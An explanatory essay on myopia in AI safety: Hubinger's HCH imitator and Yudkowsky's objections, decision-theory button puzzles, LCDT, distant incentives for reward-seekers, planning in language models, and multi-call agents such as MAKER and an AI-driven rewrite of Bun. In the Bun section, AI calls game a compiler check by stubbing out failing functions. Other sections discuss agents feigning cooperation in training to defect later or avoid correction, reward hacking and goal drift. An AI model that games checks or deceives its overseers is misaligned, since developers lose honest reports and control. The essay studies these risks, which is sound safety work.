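Under MONA, foresight comes from an overseer who scores each step. In 2021 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed getting it by imitation instead. His model's only goal would be to make its next output match what a trusted, far-sighted process would produce. It could give good advice about the next fifty years without having any goal for what happens in them.

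### What the model would imitate

Hubinger's usual example of such a process is HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may pass parts of it to copies of themselves, each of whom may do the same. If the question is whether a town should build a reservoir, the person might ask one copy how much water the town will need in 30 years and another what the dam would cost. The first copy might ask further copies about births, farming and rainfall.

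Nobody could run a large version of HCH. If everyone asks ten questions, three levels of assistants require 1,110 copies and ten levels require more than 11 billion. Hubinger wanted one model to predict the final answer by whatever method worked best, which is different from calling a model many times in a row.

To predict HCH's advice about the reservoir, the model probably has to reason about the town's future, but it judges its output only by how well it matches that advice. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that a person carrying out a simple plan is easier to imitate, so an imitator that optimized for its later accuracy might suggest a simple plan now, even if the person would have suggested something else. A myopic imitator never gives up accuracy now for accuracy later. Hubinger also expected it not to seize extra computers to improve its predictions, because an output that did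 so would be a poor match for HCH's answer.

Hubinger's plan began with describing a class of capable agents that never deceive, and the imitator was an example of this step. The next step was to find a way to recognize such agents. Developers would then start with a model too weak to deceive anyone and keep it in the class as training made it more capable. Hubinger guessed that recognizing the agents would be the hardest step.

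### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI safety, thought the first step was the hard one. His objection, partly as other commenters restated it, has four premises:

1. An AI that could decisively reduce the danger from other AIs would have to solve long-range problems. One example is designing a system of tiny machines that has to work for hours or days after the AI has finished the design.
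2. If a plan reliably brings about chosen distant results, something must have reasoned about those results.
3. It does not matter what the parts look like. A transistor has no model of the future, but a computer made of transistors can plan.
4. Reasoning that is good at reaching distant results also tends to produce deception, because deceiving people is often a useful step. No simple filter can remove the deception and keep the rest.

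If all four are true, the imitator is either too weak to be useful or about as dangerous as any other system that can do the same work. (The fourth premise comes from a commenter who was extrapolating Yudkowsky's views.)

Hubinger accepted the first three premises. He agreed that a capable imitator would have to understand long-range planning fully, but said he was proposing a single powerful reasoner with a short-sighted goal, not a far-sighted system built from short-sighted parts. Such a model could work out how a deception would succeed and still have no reason to deceive anyone, unless HCH would do so.

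A short-sighted imitator of a far-sighted process is like a chess commentator trying to guess a grandmaster's next move. The commentator may have to think ten moves ahead, but only wants to guess correctly and need not care who wins. This analogy makes Hubinger's distinction between reasoning about distant effects and aiming at them fairly convincing. It does not show that training would produce a system that only predicts, like the commentator, rather than one that tries to win, like a player.

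### What a faithful copy brings with it

An accurate imitator of HCH also copies its dangers. If HCH would deceive people in some situation, the imitator would too. Hubinger agreed, and answered that developers should imitate something that would not deceive. On this view, the imitator is no safer than HCH, but developers could run it in practice.

The proposal then needs a process to imitate that is both safe and capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but not powerful enough, and suggested more ambitious targets. For example, a model could look for the hypothesis that best combines plausibility, as HCH initially judges it, with fit to the data. In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which proposes a way to make such imitators safe, one of the theory's developers was less sure than Hubinger that HCH would not be deceptive.

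Yudkowsky's main doubt was about copying a person accurately enough. He expected other AI systems to end the world many years before anyone could do it, and less accurate copies to become lethal when developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. He added that sufficiently strange and complicated tasks could break even a perfectly simulated person, though he expected HCH to fail long before that.

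Hubinger agreed that simply training a model on examples would be unsafe, because the model would probably end up with some other goal that happened to produce similar behaviour. Another commenter asked why a model trained to imitate HCH would not simply adopt HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan for them anyway. Hubinger replied that the later steps of his plan were meant to prevent this. For the first step, he only needed the short-sighted goal to be simple enough for training to find it with guidance. One critic thought such a goal was extremely unnatural, because a system that imitates a planner has to organize its own thinking strategically, and so is already trying to do more than imitate.

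Three points remain in dispute: whether long-range reasoning tends to come with long-range aims, whether training can produce a model that aims only to match another process, and whether any process is worth matching. Experiments could provide evidence on each.

- **Aims:** Researchers could let an imitator's present answer affect how difficult its later questions are. If it gives worse answers now to get easier questions later, it cares about more than the current match. Ordinary training does not reveal this when episodes are independent, because an agent then has no way to trade one episode against another.
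- **Training:** Researchers could train many models to imitate far-sighted planners and examine how often the models acquire the planners' goals. They would have to look inside the models as well as at their behaviour. OpenAI points out that a model may pursue a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective.
- **The process:** People could try to solve hard problems while each of them sees only a small part. Replacing some of them with imitations would show whether errors grow with the number of copies. A commenter on LCDT hoped that imitations which knew their own limits would become more uncertain instead of more wrong.

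Until such results exist, Hubinger has the better argument about what kinds of agent are possible, but his critics have the better one about what training is likely to produce.

### The button and the agent's copies

Suppose developers did manage to build an agent that cares only about the current step. It might still act as if it cared about later ones. In the button example, pressing gives an agent +1 in its own episode and gives the next episode's agent −10. An agent's reward therefore depends on its own choice and on the choice of the agent before it:

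| | Previous agent pressed | Previous agent refrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | −9 | 1 |
| **Refrain** | −10 | 0 |

Pressing earns an agent 1 more than refraining, whatever the previous agent did. But suppose the agents are copies of each other and know it. An agent may then conclude that its predecessor reasoned the same way and made the same choice. Only two outcomes remain possible, −9 if both press and 0 if both refrain, so refraining looks better by 9. The agent therefore refrains, even though it gives no weight to the next agent's reward and cannot change what the previous one did.

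The copies do not have to be identical. If the agent thinks its predecessor made the same choice with probability q, the expected reward is 1 − 10q for pressing and −10(1 − q) for refraining, so refraining is better whenever q is above 55%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning, called superrationality, is correct. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends pressing. An outer loop can also make short-sighted learners cooperate with their past selves, but it does so by copying the learners that happen to cooperate. Here, a single agent can reach the same behaviour by thinking about the problem.

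How an AI understands its own identity may also matter. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (Anders and Mallen, 2026) suggests that early in reinforcement learning, a model may pursue reward for every instance that shares its weights, or even for other models. The text it learned from often refers to an AI in the singular, by the model's name. A model that counts the next episode's agent as itself would count pressing as a loss of 9 and not press, without reasoning about copies. Anders and Mallen think such motives could survive if training pushes against them only weakly or not at all.

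### Not knowing which step it is

In another version of the example, a press at any time gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. One that does not know its step has to consider that it might receive the −10 itself. If p is the probability that it is past step 1,000, pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10p, so the agent refrains when p is above 10%. For example, if it thinks it is equally likely to be at any of 1,200 steps, p is about 17% and pressing loses 0.67 on average.

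This agent refrains because it might now be the one who suffers the later consequences, though it is still as selfish and impatient as before. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use could behave well for a similar reason, if misbehaving would harm its interests slightly in one case and severely in the other.

Uncertainty about whose action counts has a similar effect. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes two myopic players in a prisoner's dilemma who face a 50% chance that the game will swap their moves. Each then expects the average of the two players' rewards. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0.5, so neither has a reason to defect.

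The essay's last example has two different buttons. STOP gives the agent +1 and ends the game. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous agent +10. The previous agent might predict what its successor will do before deciding whether to let it exist. An agent that suspects it is only part of such a prediction may press DEFERENCE to improve its chances of existing at all. Similarly, a deployed AI might defer to the goals of earlier versions of itself.

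### Agents that ignore these arguments

One remedy is to build an agent that does not reason in these ways. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls such an agent's way of reasoning a "dumb decision theory". The agent would always defect against its copies and break any deal with agents at other times. It would never doubt which step it is at, or give anything up in return for having been allowed to exist. It would also never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one.

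Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but not the last. An agent that uses it can foresee that other kinds of agent will do better on some problems, so it has a reason to become one of them. A commenter also pointed out that it is not enough for an agent to be sure who it is, because it could be sure that it is in a simulation. Developers would have to give the agent a much more specific belief about its origins, and they may not be able to control its beliefs that precisely.

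LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, takes a different approach. The agent makes each decision as follows:

1. It draws a diagram of what its action could cause and marks every decision that belongs to an agent, including its own later decisions.
2. On every path from its present action to one of those decisions, it cuts the last link.
3. It fills in those decisions with what it would have expected before choosing its action.
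4. It chooses the action with the best result in the altered diagram.

The agent can still learn that it influences people. It ignores this influence only when it chooses.

One of the test problems shows why this could prevent deception. An agent passes through a training stage and then a deployment stage, but cannot tell which one it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while cooperating leads to deployment, where defecting earns 4. An agent that always defects earns 1, but one that cooperates with probability 3/8 earns about 1.56 on average, because it sometimes cooperates in training and then defects in deployment. The LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer in training, so it calculates no benefit from waiting to defect. It always defects, so the developers discover the defection during training.

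LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent cannot ask someone to open a door, because it decides as if the request will have no effect. It would also be useless under an overseer like MONA's, since every action seems to the agent to lead to the same approval. Imitating HCH avoids this problem because HCH's answer does not depend on the model's output, so there is no causal link between them for LCDT to remove.

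### Where LCDT fails

LCDT prevents the agent from trying to change a person's choice, but not from changing what the choice does. Suppose a person is about to press button A, but the agent's objective favors what button B does. The agent can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. This achieves its objective without influencing the person's decision in the agent's diagram. LCDT's developers replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an overseer could notice it, though this helps only if someone is checking.

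The altered diagram can also contradict itself. If the agent burns a person's kite, it must still expect the person to fly it with the same probability as before. Hubinger accepted such contradictions because the agent needs the altered diagram only while making a decision. But they can lead to destructive choices, such as an agent deleting itself to free up disk space because it assumes its future self will keep producing the same output. Hubinger answered that the agent would also do this in training, where developers could notice and correct it. He wanted LCDT to guarantee that an agent misbehaves in use only if it also misbehaves in training. He did not expect LCDT to make the agent's goals good.

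That guarantee depends on marking the agents correctly. A model that describes people as collections of cells might not mark them as agents, and could then manipulate the cells. The same problem affects the model's own calculations. A prediction of HCH may contain simulated people, and an LCDT agent would misjudge any change to its calculation that worked through them. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped the agent would find a way to predict HCH without simulating agents, but acknowledged that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

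Simulated copies are a problem for LCDT as well. Someone could run 1,000 copies of the agent and reward each one for a particular action. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the copies or the original, it is 99.9% sure that the reward is available now. A simple program could give the reward, so there might be no other agent between the action and the reward, and thus no link for LCDT to cut.

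LCDT does not rule out long plans either. An agent could start building a paperclip factory if it expected its future self to continue the work, because the half-built factory does not influence anyone's decision. An agent that expected to do nothing after the present step would not start the factory, but it would also have no reason to gather information or think a problem through in stages, which could make it much less capable.

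### A far-sighted successor

A short-sighted agent can still produce something far-sighted. If it searches for a program to help answer the current question, the best program it finds may be a planner with its own goals. Under LCDT, the agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself, because it treats its future self as one of the agents it cannot influence. But an agent that does not care whether its actions create other agents will not try to avoid creating them. A commenter doubted that any design could be completely indifferent to other agents and also reliably avoid building them.

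Hubinger has described how training could also replace a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted one. Suppose developers reward an AI each day for the number of stamps it collects, but the AI wants only blue ones. While it is short-sighted, it passes up other stamps and gets less reward. If it cared about the distant future, it might collect every colour during training to avoid correction, and pursue blue stamps later. This would immediately increase its reward, so gradient descent could favour giving the AI a longer horizon if that is easier than correcting its preference for blue stamps.

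Hubinger's plan would use the current model to train the next one, with tools to check that the new model is still short-sighted. The plan only requires these tools to work on models that do not deceive. As another commenter noted, developers would need some other assurance that the more capable model was honest before they could trust the check.

### Rewards from far away

A short-sighted agent may also serve someone else's long-term plan. In February 2026, Mallen discussed a version of this problem in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* A reward-seeker is an AI that acts on what it believes its grader will reward. The worry is that it might also act for a distant party, such as a rival state or a future AI, that could credibly offer it more.

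According to *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability*, a later essay on the same problem, this would require the AI to know a lot about its situation, work out who might control its reward and what they want, and care about reward beyond the current episode. A reward-seeker that met these conditions could behave like a schemer, although it might not be one in the usual sense. The essay suggests that training would tend to remove this behavior only when serving the distant party reduces immediate reward.

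Enough myopia should make an agent ignore offers of a later reward, but it protects much less against immediate rewards. Someone could give the stamp collector stamps today in return for arranging a transfer of money tomorrow, just as a resale price rewards a one-year owner for leaving a forest standing. The simulated copies are a less ordinary way to make a distant reward immediate, because they give the agent reason to believe it may already be in the simulation where the reward is given.

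*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, 2026) warns that small rewards would satisfy many AIs of this kind, so people or other AIs who want power could easily win them over. They might not even need to break into the AI company. Nobody has shown that a distant party could influence a real AI this way, but the argument shows that an agent that wants only short-term outcomes can still advance someone else's long-term plans.

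### Applying the three tests

For the payoff test, suppose forecasters now expect the town to shrink and need much less water. HCH now advises against the reservoir, so the imitator does too. The system responds to the distant future because HCH does. If developers instead make later matches a hundred times as valuable to the imitator, its present answer should stay the same. A change would mean that the imitator was not myopic.

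The button agent that reasons about its copies passes the payoff test even though its goal is short-sighted. If the penalty falls from 10 to 0.5, each agent gets 0.5 when all of them press and 0 when none do, so this agent starts to press. An agent that ignores its copies presses at either penalty.

For the disturbance test, suppose the town rejects the reservoir and digs wells. If someone asks the imitator again, it gives the advice HCH would give to a town with wells, so the town can still end up with enough water. But if developers decide to replace the imitator, it would try to stop them only if it predicted that HCH would do so.

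The removal test replaces HCH with a person who has one minute to answer and nobody to consult. A true imitator's advice should immediately become more short-sighted. If the model keeps steering the town towards the old plan, it has acquired HCH's goals along with its methods. A capable model could hide those goals and pass the test by giving the hasty answer, so the test is more informative early in training, before the model can deceive anyone.

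## Language models called many times in a row

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training scores only how well it predicts the next one. It is therefore a short-sighted imitator too, although it imitates the many authors of its training text instead of one trusted process. Yet a model can prepare for words it will write later in the same answer. A program that calls the model thousands of times can also reach results that no single answer could.

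### Why next-token training rewards looking ahead

Asked what to call a person who studies the stars, a model may answer "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it has to predict that the next word will begin with a vowel. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* used this example to explain why even a model that only outputs the next token benefits from predicting the word after it.

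Training can also reward preparation that is no help with the next token at all. At each token, the model calculates intermediate results, which its calculations for later tokens can read. Training minimizes the sum of the prediction errors over a whole passage of n tokens:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

The calculation at token i affects the error on that token, ℓᵢ, and the error on every later token that depends on its intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the calculation to reduce these errors together, so a model can learn to do slightly worse on one token if this helps enough with later ones.

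Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. They compared it with a simpler explanation, "breadcrumbs", in which the results that help most with the current token also happen to be useful later. To distinguish the two, they trained some models myopically, by blocking the learning signal from later errors to earlier calculations. These models could still use their earlier results, but training never adjusted those results to help with later tokens.

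In one test, small models read a series of random numbers. The correct output was usually the current number, but sometimes it was a sum that depended on the previous ten. The efficient method is to do part of the calculation at each number, in case a later sum needs it. When sums came up 1% of the time, each partial calculation had a 90% chance of going unused. Ordinary models learned to do these calculations anyway and had an error of 0.096. Myopic models had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

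Predicting ordinary text required much less preparation. A small version of GPT-2, an early language model, had an error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could see only the current token had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what GPT-2 did. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, although the largest in the study had only 2.8 billion parameters.

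Preparing for later tokens is different from choosing a word because of where it leads. In pretraining the text is fixed, so a model that wrongly predicts "A" before "astronomer" still sees the author's "An" before it continues. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers may increase that pressure, because the model must continue from its own bad choices.

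### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of activity that correspond to those concepts) were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. They then inserted the "rabbit" or "green" feature while the model completed 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

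Later studies disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) altered the activity of 23 open models at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words before it. For example, one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when its activity was shifted towards words like "night". Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with a billion parameters or more. But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence of planning when a Gemma model completed the rabbit couplet. The model seemed to improvise, settling on a rhyme only near the end.

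An experiment in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This made only Gemma-3-27B switch to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models switched only when the researchers changed the activity at the rhyming word.

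Most of these models therefore seem to use the first line when they produce a rhyme. Changing the activity at the rhyming word would affect such a model's rhyme whether or not it had planned anything, so a changed rhyme is weak evidence of planning. The changed words in the middle of the line are better evidence.

Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition, in which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" before words like "accountant", and it did so less often when they switched off its features for the coming word. In couplets, the larger models could carry a rhyme forward, but the words in between did not lead up to it any better. These results are good evidence that planning over one or two words grows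 with model size, but little evidence of how far ahead much larger models can plan, especially after extensive reinforcement learning.

### What passes from one call to the next

A call to a language model takes in one text and produces another. The model's parameters stay the same, and no information carries over from earlier calls unless something outside the model supplies it again. In an AI agent, a surrounding program usually does this by adding the record of earlier messages and actions to the next prompt. This record becomes part of the model's context, all the text it can read during a call. The agent may also leave notes for itself, change files or cross items off a task list.

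Something also has to order the calls, such as a fixed loop, a person, or another call to the model that selects the next step. The order can affect the result as much as a chair's agenda affects a committee's decisions.

Mistakes also pass from one call to the next. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing s steps is pˢ. With 99% reliability per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about 0.004%. An even chance of finishing a million steps would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 million per step. This calculation is too pessimistic for tasks in which later steps can find and repair earlier mistakes, as in most software projects.

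### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose a task that allows no mistakes, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, rarely solved the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

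The researchers' system, MAKER, makes each move as follows:

1. It gives a model the overall strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returns one move and the arrangement that results.
2. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning arrangement to the next call, which makes the next move.

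Suppose the right answer has probability p and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table shows the effect for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required | Errors per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
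| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 99% | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | nearly 100% | 99% |

Each extra vote makes errors about a hundred times rarer, so the lead needed grows very slowly as the task gets longer. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that made roughly one error per thousand steps when its answers were short, so a lead of three was enough. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

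Voting is practical only because each call makes a single move. If a call had to make 100 moves, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would get them all right only 37% of the time, and two answers would count as the same vote only if they agreed on every move. The expected cost of running the model therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and it kept analysing. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

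The researchers put the same strategy in every prompt because they wanted to test whether models could carry out instructions, not whether they could work out how to solve the puzzle. A standard strategy for an even number of disks has two rules. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, that disk moves to the next peg, going from the first to the second to the third and back to the first. If it did, the next move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

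An agent can follow these rules without knowing how many moves remain or what the finished tower should look like. As with a value function, someone has already looked ahead and stored the result in a form that a short-sighted agent can use. The models could probably have supplied the plan themselves, since Meyerson and colleagues report that the models most often suggest this strategy when they aren't given one. Even then, one far-sighted answer would have come before the million short-sighted ones.

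### Results that build up without a plan

Other chains of calls reach distant results that nobody planned. Suppose a company has a model rewrite its standard reply to complaints every night, based on how many cases closed that day. One version asks customers to fill in a form. Some give up, so more cases close. In the next call, the model receives the higher count and makes the form longer. After a month the reply drives away people with serious problems, although each call was only meant to improve on the previous version.

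*Honesty to Subterfuge* found a related problem in models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. After repeatedly reflecting on their own attempts in the same context, the models could start reward hacking. They had no further training, so the change must have come from the record of earlier attempts.

An agent can also drift from its original goal as its record gets longer. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, followed agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All of them drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and faced pressure to pursue something else. This seems to be partly because agents increasingly copy patterns in the text as the context grows.

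Newer models resist this pressure better, but they can pick up drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents assigned to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. A system that uses a cheap model for early steps and a better one for later steps could therefore inherit the cheap model's weaknesses.

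*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that after small models saw a record of one of their own actions failing, every model studied was more likely to write the same action again. Telling the models not to repeat themselves did not fix the cause. Preventing repetition also has a risk, because an agent that keeps trying new actions may do more damage than one that is stuck.

Some agents keep notes between conversations, so an effect can outlast the conversation that caused it. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) tested such personal assistants and found that ordinary conversations could leave risky changes in their stored files, especially their memory files. For Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, harm scores for routine conversations were close to those for conversations where the researchers had planted an explicit injection. Agents can also leave programs running. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents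 with access to email and files responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

Similar loops can run through training. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), OpenAI trained a model with rewards for a "nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher. OpenAI then used some of that model's answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Clearing an agent's notes would not remove a habit like this, because it passes from model to model through the training data.

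Most of these cases show long-range effects without long-range steering. A background process does not restart itself if someone stops it, and an agent that copies a weaker agent's drift is not trying to reach any particular endpoint. The complaints loop comes closer to steering. If someone restored the polite original reply, the nightly revisions would probably make it worse again, because the company would still reward the number of closed cases.

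### Where a large software project kept its goal

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he wanted the new version to behave the same but be less prone to memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working in parallel at the busiest times.

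No single call had to understand the whole project, because its goal was spread over several places:

| Where | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| A porting guide | Rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust, based on a three-hour discussion between Sumner and Claude |
| A table of lifetimes | How long the program should keep each piece of data in memory |
| The old code | The behaviour that the new code had to reproduce |
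| Lists of errors | The work that remained, including about 16,000 compiler errors at one point |
| The test suite | More than a million checks that the finished program had to pass |
| Sumner | Corrections to the workflows when they went wrong |

Typically, one call wrote a change, two others checked it for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing calls were given the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Voting for identical answers would not have worked, because there are many correct ways to write the same code.

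The workflows still produced some short-sighted changes. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, some calls replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which shortened the list of errors without bringing a working program any closer. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The test suite would probably have exposed the stand-ins eventually, but it took a person to notice that the loop was optimizing the wrong short-term score.

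Once the new program was running, a workflow reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. The program later passed the full test suite on all six platforms. Sumner estimates the work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Willison (2026) found convincing signs that his own copy of Claude Code, a coding tool that runs on Bun, already used the new version.

Sumner also lists 19 errors that the rewrite introduced, all of which his team has since fixed. One began as a temporary value of 64, with a comment that a later phase would fill in the proper number. That never happened, so the maximum number of filenames that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, too low for some real projects. Evidently no task list or test made a later call act on the comment.

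### Assessing the model or the assembly

An assembly is a model together with its instructions, its stored information, the program that calls it and any people who direct it. Testing the model alone can measure how often a single step fails but cannot show what the assembly will do over many steps. GPT-4.1 mini has the same parameters whether it answers one question or makes a million moves in MAKER. The agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* looked reliable until they received another agent's record.

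Testing only assemblies would also leave gaps. Anyone with access to a model can write a new loop for it, so a developer cannot test every assembly in advance. Reading the notes and task lists would not reveal a plan that exists only in the model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen observed little complex planning in the models they studied, but they warn that internal planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people who monitor its written reasoning.

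The two kinds of test therefore answer different questions. Researchers have to examine the model to find out what it can plan within one answer and whether it has aims of its own. To find the horizon of a long task, they also have to examine what each call receives, what it can change and what decides whether another call follows. For the Bun rewrite, that means examining the porting guide, the tests and Sumner as well as Claude.

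### Rules and designs that rely on a short horizon

Suppose a law restricted AI systems that plan far ahead, and regulators identified them by how long their training tasks lasted. A model trained only on tasks of a few minutes would be exempt. A user could then write a year-long plan, put it in every prompt and call the model in a loop. The regulators' test would miss this system's long horizon because it would measure only the model's training tasks.

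A law that covered every assembly with distant effects would be too broad, since it would include a calendar program that sends annual reminders. More useful criteria would be whether an assembly changes its steps to reach a distant goal, how much it can do, and whether people can stop it. But regulators would find these harder to check, because users can change a prompt or a loop long after a model's release.

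Designs that remove a model's goals face a similar difficulty. For example, a model might have no goals and only estimate probabilities. A program queries it for the probability that each available action will bring about some result within a year, takes the action with the highest probability, and repeats. The program is then making greedy choices based on a value function, so the combined system can carry out a long plan even though neither the model nor the program has a long-term goal of its own.

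The same model could act as a safeguard by blocking any action whose estimated risk of serious harm is too high. The risk limit would have to account for the number of calls, because a thousand actions that each carry an independent risk of 0.1% carry a combined risk of 63%. Checking actions separately could also miss harm that comes from a combination of them, such as when one call copies a password into a file and another publishes the file.

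The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about using short-horizon systems for long work. In a report on AI systems that might scheme, he argues that much AI safety research consists of fairly short tasks, such as running experiments, testing security and finding bugs in code. For longer projects, he gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. They ask an AI that optimizes only for the reward for its next suggestion. If the person can recognize good suggestions, the AI earns the most reward by making them, and a series of such suggestions could achieve the goal.

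The person's judgment plays the same role as the overseer's approval in MONA. The example also depends on good steps being easier to recognize than to think of. This is Carlsmith's main reason for worrying less than Yudkowsky does that superhuman long-range work requires a dangerous long-range planner. If the person judges badly, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but do not work, which would be much less harmful than plans for an AI takeover.

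Carlsmith acknowledges several reasons for doubt. People may be unable to check the steps that matter most, and developers may be unable to ensure that an AI has only short-term goals. AI systems trained directly for long-term results may also be more useful, and he thinks people might well build them anyway. Some long-range concern is also desirable, since developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb set to go off in ten years.

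Carlsmith also agrees that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term optimizer. In Yudkowsky's version of this worry, a planner is one line of code away from being dangerous. Carlsmith replies that many technologies are dangerous in the wrong hands, which is a different problem from a system that pursues dangerous goals by itself. Controlling who can run a powerful loop may prevent the first problem but not the second. However, some of the loops described earlier fit neither description. The people who had routine chats with their assistants did not intend harm, and the assistants did not need harmful goals to leave risky instructions in their own memory files.

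### Applying the three tests

Suppose the tower in MAKER's puzzle should end up on the second peg instead of the third. The agents would still follow the rules in their prompts and build it on the third, so they fail the payoff test. The process passes if it includes the researchers, because they can rewrite the rules so that the smallest disk moves around the pegs in the opposite direction. The Bun rewrite passes for much the same reason, because Sumner could have changed the porting guide if he had wanted more natural Rust instead of a close copy of the old code. Thousands of later calls would then have written different code.

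MAKER does badly on the disturbance test, even though it made no errors. For example, with two disks, suppose the smaller disk moves to the second peg and someone then puts it on the third. Agents that follow the two rules move the larger disk to the second peg, the smaller to the first, the larger to the third, the smaller to the second, the larger to the first and the smaller to the third. These six moves return the disks to where they were just after the disturbance, so the agents repeat the cycle forever. Voting protects each step from mistakes, but it cannot correct a chain that follows its rules from the wrong position. The Bun workflows recover much better, because a damaged function is likely to fail a test and go back on the list of errors. They recover only from damage that the tests or reviewers can detect, so the filename limit stayed too low until the bug was found.

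Ma and Rui's experiment is close to a removal test within a single answer. Replacing the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in the other models, which still had access to the rhyming word. Removing the strategy from MAKER's prompts would be inconclusive, because the model may already have learned it. The Bun project had more than one carrier. Without the porting guide, each call could still translate its file and the tests would still help correct the program's behaviour, but the files would probably fit together badly. The calls could still follow the guide if the tests were removed, but Sumner would have had no reliable way to tell when the new program behaved like the old one.
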